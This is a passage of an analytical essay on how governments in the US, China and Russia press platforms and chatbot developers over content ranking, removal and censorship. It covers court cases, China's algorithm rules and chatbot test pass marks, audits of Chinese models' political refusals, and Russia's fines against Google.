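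Companies can count removed videos by web address, but they can't count changes to a chatbot's answers this way. One sentence in a system prompt may change millions of answers, none of which existed when a ministry made its request. A useful report on such requests would have to describe each one, including who asked, what they wanted and what the company changed.

### A demand to change the algorithm

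Meta already publishes descriptions of this kind for a few of the requests it receives about its feeds. In August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based social network, to limit the spread of posts and topics about a 2025 traffic incident. If Meta refused, Vietnam might restrict access to Threads. Meta concluded that the posts broke none of its rules and did not qualify for demotion under its guidelines. It still removed specific topics from the "Trending Now" list in Vietnam, and says it did so to keep Threads available there. Users could still see the posts in their feeds and search for them.

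This is a rare public record of a government asking for a change in ranking, and Meta deserves credit for including the threat. But Meta chooses which cases to describe, and this one would probably add little or nothing to its statistics, which count pieces of content. In the same month, the ministry asked Meta to restrict 100 pages and profiles linked to activists and overseas political groups. Meta temporarily restricted 23 of them, and its statistics can count those restrictions.

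Officials can also press for a general change without naming any posts. Fathima Zahra H reports that on October 10, 2026, India's technology ministry issued an advisory asking Meta to make sure that its recommendation algorithms do not disproportionately amplify a single viewpoint. A count of restricted items does not show whether Meta changed its ranking in response or whose posts lost reach.

### Calls, meetings and anticipation

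TikTok's *Government Removal Requests Report* (2023) says that the company honours requests made "through the proper channels". This rule is sensible because it discourages officials from phoning employees they know, but a report that counts only those requests will miss any such calls. Takedown notices that officials send through India's Sahyog portal can at least be counted, whereas a minister's remark over lunch with a platform's lobbyist leaves nothing to count, and the lobbyist may not think of it as a request.

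Companies have practical reasons to leave informal contacts with officials out of their reports. Legal teams log documents that cite a law and name a post, but someone would have to decide whether a complaint in a meeting was a request. Disclosure could also annoy officials whose goodwill the company needs. One proposal before Congress in 2026 would shift part of the burden to federal officials by having them log their communications with platforms.

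American lawmakers have less room to force the companies to report. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against part of a California law that required platforms to describe how they moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. TikTok's American operator therefore left those disclosures out of its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). A law that only required companies to count government requests might hold up better in court, because those counts are plainer facts.

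Even a log of every call from officials would omit the changes a company made without being asked, so a zero in a transparency report is hard to interpret. Techeconomy suggests that China sent TikTok no removal requests because its power over TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, makes formal requests unnecessary. A more mundane explanation is that TikTok does not operate in mainland China, so Chinese officials have no local version to complain about. Both explanations could be true.

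## 2021 to 2023: the White House, the platforms and posts about Covid

Most of what is known about how the Biden administration pressed platforms over ranking comes from emails that the writers expected to stay private. Missouri and Louisiana sued the administration on May 5, 2022, and in July a judge let them demand documents, according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office. Five individuals joined the case, saying that platforms had removed their posts or made them harder to find. They were the epidemiologists Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, who had written an article against lockdowns, and a psychiatrist, an activist and the owner of a news website. The House Judiciary Committee later obtained more emails from the companies.

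### What officials asked for

The Fifth Circuit's *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, gives the fullest judicial account of the emails. White House officials and the Surgeon General's office began writing to Facebook, Twitter and Google, which owns YouTube, in early 2021. Some officials asked for removals, and one told a platform to take a post down "ASAP" and to watch for others like it. The platforms often agreed, and one gave officials a portal that automatically prioritized their reports.

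Officials also asked many questions about demotion. One pressed Facebook for details of its policies at least twelve times and asked how much content it was demoting and how much misinformation it was leaving alone. Another official wrote that the White House probably did not want vaccine-hesitant posts removed, but that "slowing it down seems reasonable".

After a meeting in March 2021, Facebook sent the White House a list of commitments. One was to reduce the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination but contained no "actionable misinformation". Facebook described these posts as often true, but sometimes sensational or alarming. Deleting true posts that broke no rule would have been awkward, but Facebook could show them to fewer people without telling their authors.

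In April 2021 the White House complained about a popular Facebook video in which Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, suggested that the vaccines might not work. Facebook replied that the video did not qualify for removal but that the company had labelled and demoted it. Rob Flaherty, the White House's director of digital strategy, asked what demotion meant when people had already shared the video 40,000 times. He ended with "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection", a reference to the attack on the Capitol that January. Facebook answered that it had demoted the video by 50% for seven days while it waited for fact-checkers, and that it would keep demoting the video even though they had not checked it.

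The 50% presumably refers to the video's ranking score, and halving that score does not necessarily halve the number of viewers. Flaherty's question about how many people were still seeing the video was therefore sensible, whether or not it was appropriate for him to ask.

The White House also asked platforms to promote some content. When the authorities paused use of one Covid vaccine, the White House asked a platform to use "algorithmic amplification" to show a favourable review of the vaccine to as many people as possible. One company told officials it was "keen to amplify any messaging you want us to project". The Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, publicly urged platforms to promote trusted experts and to redesign their algorithms so that they did not spread misinformation. The judges spent much less time on promotion, because the plaintiffs had sued over suppression.

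Other agencies mostly supplied information. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told companies which claims about Covid were false, and one company wrote that it could remove several claims "as soon as the CDC debunks them". The FBI warned the platforms about foreign hacking operations. It also flagged posts by Americans that gave the wrong voting hours or procedures, and the platforms removed about half of what it flagged. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) passed on complaints from local election officials.

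### July 2021

The dispute became public on July 15, 2021, when Murthy and the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, criticised the platforms at a press conference. Psaki asked the companies to limit the reach of misinformation, act faster and promote "quality information". She pointed out that some accounts the White House had flagged were still active. The next day Biden said the platforms were "killing people". A few days later a White House official said the administration was reviewing the platforms' legal liability under Section 230, the law that shields them from liability for users' posts. In 2022 Psaki again mentioned reforming Section 230 and antitrust law as ways to hold the companies accountable.

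Facebook asked the White House what it could do to "get back to a good place". Within days it told Murthy that it had expanded its list of false claims to remove. It began removing posts by the "disinfo dozen", anti-vaccine influencers whom the White House had singled out, although it had earlier told officials that they were not breaking its rules. It also made some pages harder to find even though they had not reached its threshold for removal.

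It is unclear how seriously the companies took the talk of Section 230. Only Congress could change the law, and Biden had called for its repeal in January 2020, before the dispute over Covid posts began. Antitrust was a more immediate worry for Facebook. A judge dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against the company in June 2021, and in July the agency was deciding whether to refile it, which it did in August. This does not prove that the commission cared about vaccine posts, but Facebook had good reason to keep the administration happy.

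### Two readings of the emails

The plaintiffs believed that the government's pressure campaign had worked. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) wrote that the requests came with implied threats of heavier regulation, antitrust action and more liability for users' posts. The strongest evidence for this reading is what Facebook's executives told one another. Until May 2021 the company removed posts claiming that Covid was man-made. When a colleague asked why, one vice president answered that the administration and others had been pressing the company to do more. Alito (2024), in *Murthy v. Missouri*, quoted Mark Zuckerberg as writing that when the company compromised its standards under pressure from an administration, "we'll often regret it later".

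On the other reading, the companies were mostly applying policies they already had. They had started removing Covid misinformation in early 2020, when Donald Trump was president. Twitter also blocked a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop, one of the plaintiffs' grievances, under Trump. Companies had their own reasons to act, including nervous advertisers, bad press and executives who did not want to spread dangerous medical advice. They also refused requests fairly often, and the FBI's succeeded 50% of the time.

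Some of the most damaging emails look different in context. In Techdirt's *5th Circuit Cleans Up District Court's Silly Jawboning Ruling* (2023), the technology writer Mike Masnick complained that the states had quoted emails misleadingly. In one, sent on the day of the July press conference, Flaherty swore at Facebook and demanded an answer "today" about a technical fault that had stopped Biden's Instagram account from gaining followers. The demand to remove an account "immediately" concerned a Twitter account impersonating Biden's granddaughter. The Supreme Court's majority later called some of the trial judge's findings "clearly erroneous", as the Council on Foreign Relations noted.

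The influence of government pressure probably differed from one decision to another. Facebook already demoted posts temporarily while fact-checkers reviewed them, which explains the first seven days of the Carlson video's demotion. It doesn't explain why Facebook kept demoting the video after that, even though it had found no grounds to remove it. The removal of the "disinfo dozen" is also hard to explain without White House pressure, because Facebook changed its position on the same people within weeks. In their dealings with the CDC, the companies often made contact first.

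Lakier thinks the administration's critics were right to worry but wrong to call the threat unprecedented. She argues that the campaign was unusually large because the platforms are large, and that the evidence suggests it was less effective than earlier campaigns. Her claim about effectiveness seems right for removals, since nearly every bookseller obeyed the police lists of the 1950s. It is harder to judge for demotion, because the emails contain promises of "stronger demotions" but little data on who lost readers.

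### The Zuckerberg and Google letters

On August 26, 2024, Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. He said that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta for months to censor Covid content, including humour and satire, and had been frustrated when it disagreed. He called the pressure wrong and said he regretted not speaking out. He also wrote that the decisions were Meta's own, including changes it made after the pressure. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible behaviour and that companies should make independent choices.

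Both sides could quote this letter, since it confirms the pressure but does not identify a post that Meta removed or demoted because of it. The timing is also a reason for caution, because Zuckerberg had a strong incentive to tell Republicans what they wanted to hear. Jordan's committee had subpoenaed Meta and come close to a contempt vote against him in 2023, and Trump, the Republican presidential candidate, had warned him by nickname in a post about jailing people for election fraud. Still, the letter is consistent with what Zuckerberg wrote privately in 2021, when he was not writing to Republicans.

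Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that Facebook had demoted a *New York Post* story about the Biden family in 2020, after FBI warnings about Russian disinformation, while waiting for fact-checkers to review it. He said Facebook should not have demoted the story and that Meta no longer demotes posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

Google's lawyers gave the company's account in a letter to Jordan on September 23, 2025. They wrote that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Google over Covid videos that did not break its rules. They called it "unacceptable and wrong" for any government to try to dictate how the company moderates content, and said that YouTube would let creators apply to return if it had banned them under rules it has since dropped. But they also wrote that Google kept developing and enforcing its policies independently, and they did not say that YouTube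 gave in to the pressure on any particular video.

Google's lawyers were answering a subpoena from the president's party while the Justice Department was suing Google over its search and advertising businesses. Six days later YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over his suspension in 2021. The companies' earlier denials deserve similar scepticism, because Meta and Google made them while defending lawsuits by banned users, which they could have lost by admitting to government control. The emails from 2021 are better evidence than anything either company has written since.

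### O'Handley and the flagged tweet

While the Missouri case was moving through the courts, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided two smaller ones. The plaintiff in *O'Handley v. Weber* (March 2023) was Rogan O'Handley, a lawyer and conservative commentator. After the 2020 election he tweeted that fraud was rampant and that California should audit every ballot. An office of California's secretary of state reported the tweet to Twitter as disinformation. Twitter labelled it and, after several more of his tweets about the election, suspended his account.

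O'Handley alleged that Twitter almost always took down the tweets that the office flagged, but the judges ruled against him. They found that the request came with "no strings attached" and that nothing suggested California would punish Twitter for refusing. In their view, Twitter had read the tweet and made its own decision under its own rules, and the First Amendment allows an official to persuade a company just as any other speaker might.

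The Ninth Circuit set a high bar for encouragement as well. An official's involvement makes a company's decision the government's only if it overwhelms the company's own choice and practically compels it to act. Lakier criticizes both this standard and the force test on the grounds that a company with little at stake gives in long before anything overwhelms it.

### Senator Warren and Amazon's algorithms

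The other case was directly about ranking. In September 2021 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Amazon's chief executive about *The Truth About COVID-19*, a book by Joseph Mercola and Ronnie Cummins with a foreword by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. When her staff searched Amazon for "COVID-19" and for "vaccine", the book came up first both times, with a best-seller label. Warren wrote that by giving customers false and misleading information, Amazon was following "an unethical, unacceptable, and potentially unlawful course of action". She asked for a public report on the effects of its algorithms and a plan to change them so they stopped promoting Covid misinformation, and she published the letter.

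The authors, the publisher and Kennedy sued for an order making Warren take the letter off her website and retract it. A trial judge refused, and in May 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in *Kennedy v. Warren*.

To tell coercion from persuasion, the judges used a four-factor test that the Second Circuit had developed from the 1963 Rhode Island ruling. No single factor settles a case. Courts look at the official's word choice and tone, whether the company took the message as a threat, whether the official had power over the company, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences.

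Warren's tone was strong, but she made a request rather than an order, and she did not press Amazon repeatedly until it gave in. As one senator out of a hundred, she could not penalise Amazon on her own. The judges said that the same letter might be inherently coercive if it came from a police officer or an executive official who could act alone. They were less concerned than the authors about her phrase "potentially unlawful". They held that a vague reference to legal liability does not turn persuasion into a threat unless the official clearly alleges a violation or threatens a specific enforcement action.

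The judges found no evidence that Amazon had changed its algorithms because of the letter, or felt that it had to. Amazon did stop advertising the book, but the judges thought this was more likely a response to general concern about Covid misinformation.

The ruling looks right on the evidence the judges had, since a single senator's public letter is much less threatening than a police visit. The point about the algorithms is weaker than it sounds, though. The plaintiffs could see that Amazon had stopped advertising the book, but if it had quietly moved the book from first place to thirtieth in some searches, their only evidence would have been their sales figures and their own searches. A factor that requires proof of the company's reaction is harder to satisfy when the reaction is a change in ranking. Warren also benefited from making her request publicly, because anyone could read it and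 object.

### Judge Doughty's injunction

On July 4, 2023, Terry Doughty, the federal trial judge in Louisiana, ruled for the states and the five individuals. He wrote that the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history" if their allegations were true, a condition people often leave out when they quote him.

Doughty's order was a preliminary injunction, meant to last until a trial. It had ten prohibitions and covered the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the CDC, the FBI, CISA, the State Department, and Anthony Fauci's infectious disease institute. Officials could not meet, call or write to social media companies with the aim of "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing" them to remove protected speech or reduce its reach. Some prohibitions went further and barred officials from asking for reports on moderation or telling platforms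 to look out for certain posts. Doughty made exceptions for subjects such as crime and national security.

The main problem with this order is that it prohibited "urging" and "encouraging", which are ordinary persuasion. On appeal, the Fifth Circuit found that nine of the ten prohibitions risked banning lawful conduct and that officials could not tell what the wording allowed. It was unclear, for example, whether the Surgeon General could publicly urge platforms to keep cigarette advertisements away from children.

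### The Fifth Circuit's two tests

The appeals court still agreed with much of Doughty's conclusion. It held that a platform's decision could become the government's if officials either coerced the company or significantly encouraged it. To assess coercion, the court used the four factors, and its results can be compared with those in Warren's case.

| Factor | Warren and Amazon | White House and Surgeon General | FBI |
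|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Strong, but a request | Angry, urgent and repeated | Not plainly threatening |
| Company's reaction | No sign that it felt threatened | Platforms changed policies and reported back | Platforms removed posts and changed rules |
| Power over the company | None on her own | Directs the federal agencies | Law enforcement |
| Adverse consequences | Nothing specific | Legal reform, antitrust, being "held accountable" | Unstated, but it had the means |
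| Court's conclusion | Persuasion | Probably coercion | Probably coercion |

The case against the White House is the stronger of the two. Flaherty and his colleagues kept asking after they had received an answer, and one told Facebook that the White House was considering its "options on what to do about it". The judges called the platforms' response to the July criticism "total compliance", which was an overstatement, since they acknowledged elsewhere that platforms had sometimes refused. But a threat can violate the First Amendment even when the victim ignores it, as Posner wrote about the sheriff and the card companies.

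The finding against the FBI rests largely on its status as a law enforcement agency. Its messages contained no threats, and the judges inferred that the platforms felt threatened mainly from the fact that they acted. That is weak evidence, because the platforms left up half of the posts. The Ninth Circuit had found no coercion where Twitter allegedly removed nearly everything a state election office flagged. But a request from a law enforcement agency carries more weight than one from a state election office. Volokh (2025), a law professor who testified to a Senate committee about jawboning, compares a regulated company to an employee listening to the boss. The Supreme Court has recognised in labour cases that workers pick up hints from an employer that a more independent listener would miss. Volokh therefore suggests that senior officials should make it clearer that a request carries no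 threat.

The Fifth Circuit defined significant encouragement as active, meaningful government control over a company's decision, through either entanglement in how the company decides or direct involvement in carrying the decision out. It contrasted two older cases. In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, a 1982 nursing home case, doctors used their own professional standards to decide whether to move patients, so the decision was private. In a 1984 case about a Louisiana racecourse, state officials on site could overrule management's choice of who got a stall, so the court treated a refusal as the state's decision.

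The judges found the CDC's role closer to that of the state in the racecourse case. The CDC had no power over the platforms and never threatened them. But the platforms asked it which claims were false, rewrote their rules to match its answers and, in one case, had it proofread their labels. The court held that the platforms were no longer applying independent standards, so their decisions counted as the government's. It found that the White House, the FBI and CISA had also influenced the platforms this much.

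The Fifth Circuit said that its reading matched the Ninth Circuit's in *O'Handley*, but the CDC would probably have won under that decision, because platforms were free to ignore its advice. The argument for the Fifth Circuit's version is that an agency that helps to write a policy on demotion doesn't need to ask again, because the software applies the policy to every later post. The argument against it is that a company still uses its own judgment when it asks a health agency what is true about a vaccine, and agencies might stop answering if they could be held responsible for what the company does with their advice. *Silencing the Administrative State* (Delfino, 2024) criticised the court's definition as "expansive and unprecedented".

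That criticism is more persuasive for the CDC, which mostly answered questions within its expertise, than for the White House. The White House sent Facebook a document recommending changes to how the company demoted posts and removed users, with a note that the document was "circulating around the building". It is harder to argue that a company made its own decision when it adopts such changes.

The court itself had trouble drawing the line. Its first opinion, on September 8, 2023, cleared CISA. On October 3, after the plaintiffs asked it to reconsider, the court replaced that opinion with one finding that CISA had probably broken the law. It emphasised that CISA had told platforms whether the posts it forwarded were true and had pushed them towards stricter rules. The court did not extend this finding to the State Department, which had only explained foreign propaganda techniques, or to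 Fauci's institute, which had apparently never contacted the platforms.

The Fifth Circuit kept one of Doughty's ten prohibitions and rewrote it to bar officials from coercing or significantly encouraging social media companies to suppress or reduce protected speech, "including through altering their algorithms". That wording would have covered requests to change a weight or a multiplier as well as requests to delete a post. The Supreme Court suspended the order later that October, and in June 2024 it reversed the ruling by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. The parties settled in 2026 with a consent decree, a court-approved agreement.

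## 2021 to 2026: China and Russia put ranking under state rules

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on March 1, 2022, a year and a half before the Fifth Circuit issued its order in October 2023. They require platforms to run their algorithms in line with official values, and they cover feeds, search results, trending lists, and the software that assigns orders to delivery riders.

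The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy director of the Communist Party's propaganda department. Wan Xinrong, a scholar of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, quotes Xi Jinping's instruction to steer algorithms with "mainstream" values and so get better at guiding public opinion. In practice, mainstream values are those the Party endorses. Earlier draft rules more bluntly told companies to direct users to approved material on subjects such as Xi Jinping Thought, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'*.

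### The 2022 rules on feeds and trending lists

DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), from a Stanford University project, provides the full text in English. Article 6 requires companies to uphold mainstream values and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting content. Under Article 11, companies must let staff intervene manually and must actively show content that fits mainstream values on front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. In the ranking formula, this means companies must apply a multiplier above one to approved material in the places people look first. The rules don't specify how large the multiplier should be or which items should get it.

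Article 14 forbids companies from using algorithms to hide information, recommend it excessively or rig trending lists and search results in order to influence public opinion. But Article 11 requires platforms to promote approved stories. Article 13 bars them from carrying news from outlets outside a range set by the state, so reports from unapproved newspapers should not appear in the feed. Under Article 10, companies may not record keywords from unlawful or "harmful" information as a user's interests.

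Article 12 looks like an endorsement of demotion in DigiChina's English version, which encourages "content de-weighting". The Chinese term, *quchong*, means removing duplicates.

A service that can sway public opinion or mobilise people must register within ten working days of launch. The company files the algorithm's type, field of use and a self-assessment, and updates the filing when these change. Article 27 also requires a security assessment. Article 28 lets officials assess the algorithm themselves, suggest corrections and set a deadline for making them.

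Article 17 also gives users the right to switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and to see and delete the tags that the system has attached to them. European Union law later gave users of large platforms a similar option. Article 11 still applies to the front page and the trending list when a user switches off personalisation.

A company that breaks Article 14 or fails to register faces a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, roughly $14,000. The rules set no fine for neglecting the duty to promote mainstream values, leaving that to other laws. A large platform would hardly notice a fine of this size, so its reasons to obey must lie mostly in the regulator's other powers, which include licences and orders to suspend updates.

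### Pass marks for chatbots

China extended this approach to chatbots in August 2023 with its interim measures on generative AI. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the measures cover any generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China. Generated content must uphold "socialist core values" and must not incite people to subvert the state or undermine national unity. Services able to sway opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, a duty that the consultancy Asia Growth Partners traces to the 2022 rules.

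The national cybersecurity standards committee set out how to test a model in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* of February 2024. A national standard built on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of socialist core values, and sets these pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
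|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last row matters because the questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by training the model to avoid politics. Assessors also have to find at least nine in ten of the model's answers acceptable, which gives the developer a reason to teach it the official account as well as when to refuse to answer.

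By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed registration, according to a 2026 review in the CAC's magazine, *Zhongguo Wangxin*.

### The authorities' case for the rules

Chinese officials argue that companies left to themselves rank for profit, which harms users and workers. Zhuang (2026), in *Better Serving the Nation and Benefiting the People through Governance of the Online Ecosystem*, lists addictive design, biased algorithms and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. He also mentions deepfakes and "data poisoning", the planting of false material for models to learn from. An editorial on the online ecosystem in *Qiushi* (2026), the Party's theory journal, adds fraud, the exposure of private details, and sellers who talk older people into buying bogus health products.

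Some of these complaints and the worry about private manipulation are hard to dispute. In 2020 the CAC summoned the head of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, for interfering with discussion of a scandal about an executive at Alibaba, which owned a large stake in Weibo. The regulator made Weibo suspend its trending list for a week. Article 14 now forbids companies from interfering in this way.

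China's rules also protect workers more than those of many democracies do. Article 20 requires companies that use software to assign work to protect workers' pay and rest. In January 2026 regulators issued a list of banned algorithm practices for services such as food delivery and ride-hailing. *Zhongguo Wangxin* reports that platforms made 63 changes as a result, including to how they allocate orders, estimate delivery times and take commission. The campaign also targeted unfair pricing and excessive penalties for late deliveries, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). A Chinese article translated by CSIS, an American think tank, presents the right to switch off recommendations as a response to what users wanted and as a global precedent.

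The other half of the official case is keeping the Party in power. Zhuang quotes Xi as saying that the Party cannot govern for long unless it masters the internet. The *Qiushi* editorial blames online agitation for unrest in the Middle East and riots in Western cities, and describes the struggle over online space as a contest for people's hearts. It reports that over 95% of people are satisfied with campaigns to clean up the internet and that over 90% rate information security as neutral or better. The second figure groups neutral answers with favorable ones, and people in China have reasons to be careful when answering surveys about state policy.

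The protections for users and workers are worth having, but they would work just as well without Articles 6 and 11. For example, the state can bar platforms from punishing couriers for late deliveries without also regulating what belongs on the trending list.

### Enforcement and new legislation

Zhuang reports that between 2021 and 2025 the CAC ran more than 60 special campaigns, removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts. He does not separate fraud and pornography from political criticism, so these totals show the scale of the campaigns but little about their effect on debate. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a campaign against false information, impersonation and other misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps by September 2026.

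The CAC pays particular attention to trending lists. In September 2025 it publicly rebuked Xiaohongshu, Kuaishou and Weibo, partly for giving celebrity trivia the top places. Zhuang wants tighter management of the lists and further changes to how platforms distribute traffic. A *Qiushi* website commentary of December 5, 2026 calls for embedding mainstream values in recommendation and distribution, so that the pursuit of traffic does not weaken those values.

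In July 2026 the CAC published a new draft of China's basic regulation on internet services, which would grow from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China seeks to rewrite internet rulebook, expand AI and platform oversight* (2026). The CAC's draft text (2026) would require online services to uphold the Party's leadership, and their staff to follow the correct "political direction" and guidance of public opinion. A new section on AI would forbid companies to force AI services on users or to use algorithms to disrupt public opinion, according to Yicai's summary of the draft (2026).

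The draft would also require platforms that detect a risk of online abuse to act against suspicious accounts, for example by limiting their reach, and to report sharp rises in views or comments to the authorities. A legal scholar told China Central Television's news service (2026) that early limits can stop mass harassment before it spreads. Officials could also learn from these reports which arguments are spreading fastest, depending on how broadly they define abuse. A separate bill against cyberbullying would restrict the recommendation of abusive posts and expose companies to heavy fines, according to Caixin's *China Drafts Sweeping Anti-Cyberbullying Law, Targets Tech Platforms* (2026). Neither the draft nor the bill had passed by December 2026, when Zhuang listed both among the tasks ahead.

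### Why officials still send private instructions

Chinese officials do a great deal of jawboning even though they have these laws. After the death in February 2020 of Li Wenliang, the doctor who had warned colleagues about Covid, propaganda officials sent news sites and platforms confidential orders, which *The New York Times* and ProPublica later obtained. The officials told them to send no push notifications about him and to remove him gradually from the trending topics, which would be less noticeable than a sudden disappearance.

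AI developers also get unwritten guidance. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that CAC officials tested models by asking them batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi. An employee at one company said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors what to change, guessed, and passed months later.

Vague laws make this kind of contact necessary. An editor at Weibo cannot tell from the phrase "mainstream values" whether a particular flood belongs on tonight's list, so an official has to call. An instruction given by phone also leaves no public text to quote or appeal against. Broad formal powers make these informal requests more effective, because a company that knows how much power the CAC has over it may hear even a polite call as a threat. Useful features come about this way too. *Zhongguo Wangxin* credits the CAC with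 "guiding" platforms to add a "not interested" button and a one-click tool for escaping an information cocoon.

### What audits of Chinese chatbots found

Researchers cannot watch officials test a model, but they can put the same questions to the released version. For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics and repeated the exercise 100 times. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers and more false ones. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

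A model might avoid these subjects because its Chinese training text had already been censored. Pan and Xu therefore also asked the questions in English, and the Chinese models were still more evasive than the American ones. This suggests that developers made deliberate choices that added to the effect of censored data, although outsiders cannot measure how much each contributes.

Other audits used harsher questions and produced higher numbers. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI models, sent DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party, and the model refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo wrote the prompts to provoke refusals, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives four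 times as often as American models did. The US government wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones, but the centre's finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

The repeated narratives are more concerning than the refusals. Someone whose chatbot declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but someone who gets a fluent summary of the official view of Taiwan may not realize that anything was left out. The standard's limit on refusals pushes developers towards having their chatbots repeat the official view.

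Developers can undo some of this censorship when a model's weights are public. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released a version that answered questions about them. Public services in China have to pass the tests, so users there can't get such a version as easily.

### Russia's 2023 law and its domestic platforms

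Russia's law on recommendation technologies, in force since October 1, 2023, requires the owners of websites and apps to tell users that they use such technologies. Denuo's *New law on recommendation algorithms* (2023) explains that owners must also publish the rules for how the technologies work, in Russian and free of charge. These requirements mostly read like consumer protection, and the law contains no duty to promote official values. Savchenko and Semenov, two Russian legal scholars, note that companies usually use the technologies to promote goods.

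The law also forbids recommending information "in violation of the legislation of the Russian Federation", as Mondaq words it. That phrase covers every other Russian restriction on speech, including the ban on "discrediting" the armed forces. If a company breaks the law, Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, sends a notice and then demands that it stop using its recommendation system. MV Legal, a law firm, writes that telecom operators block the service in Russia if the company does not comply within 24 hours. Pepeliaev Group, another law firm, notes that the law does not apply to state bodies, so they can rank content on government portals however they like without explaining how.

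For domestic platforms, ownership has mattered more than this law. In December 2021 companies linked to the state gas company Gazprom took control of VK, Russia's largest social network. Its new chief executive was Vladimir Kiriyenko, whose father is one of President Vladimir Putin's most senior aides. In 2022 the search company Yandex sold VK its news service and Zen, its personalised feed. Before the sale, the independent news site Meduza reported that the top stories on Yandex's news service came from a short list of outlets acceptable to the Kremlin. Even if the software ranked those stories neutrally, it could still produce a pro-Kremlin front page, because officials had influenced which stories it could choose from.

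### Google and the European Court of Human Rights

Russia had less influence over foreign platforms and turned to fines. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025) describes how, from January 2021, Roskomnadzor could seek large fines against sites that ignored its takedown requests. That September it asked Google to block eight YouTube videos and channels. Google blocked five inside Russia but refused to block the other three, including a video supporting the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, because it considered them legitimate political speech.

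In December 2021 a Moscow magistrate fined Google LLC, the American parent company, 7.2 billion roubles (€87 million). The fine was 5% of the combined revenue of several Google companies in Russia, although Google LLC itself had earned only 40 million roubles there. In July 2022, after Google refused to remove reports on the invasion of Ukraine, the magistrate raised the rate to 10% and fined it 21.1 billion roubles.

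Russian courts also ordered Google to carry speech. In 2020 YouTube had suspended Tsargrad TV, a nationalist channel whose owner was under American and European sanctions for supporting separatists in Ukraine. A Moscow court ordered Google to restore the channel or pay 100,000 roubles a day, with the penalty doubling every week. Tsargrad's advertising had brought in about 24,400 roubles a day. The total penalty would pass a billion roubles in the eleventh week, but an appeal court capped it at a billion for the first nine months.

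Google restored the channel the day after it learned of the appeal ruling, but without advertising income. A bailiff appointed an expert, who reported within a day that this was not enough. The bailiff then transferred a billion roubles from Google's Russian subsidiary to Tsargrad, which said it would spend the money supporting the invasion. State-owned and pro-government channels brought more than twenty similar claims, and by Google's calculation the penalties exceeded $16 trillion by September 2022. Google's Russian subsidiary went bankrupt.

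On July 8, 2025, seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Google's freedom of expression by punishing it for keeping videos up and by forcing it to host the Tsargrad channel. They found that the fines compelled platforms "to act as censors of political speech". They noted that Russia had invoked the public's right to information on Tsargrad's behalf while demanding the removal of independent war reporting.

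Judge Darian Pavli agreed with the result but criticised the reasoning on Tsargrad. He warned that his colleagues' focus on the size of the penalties might lead readers to infer that a smaller penalty for refusing to host the channel would have been lawful. His objection is a good one, because most governments that want a platform to carry a friendly channel will seek penalties far below $16 trillion.

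The judgment could have little effect on Russia. Russia had stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on September 16, 2022, and the Court had jurisdiction only because the events happened before that date. The Russian government submitted no arguments. In June 2022 Russia had passed a law against carrying out the Court's judgments that became final after March 15 of that year. Google did not ask for compensation, so the judges awarded none. Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation, still reports to the Council of Europe on what Russia has done about the ruling.

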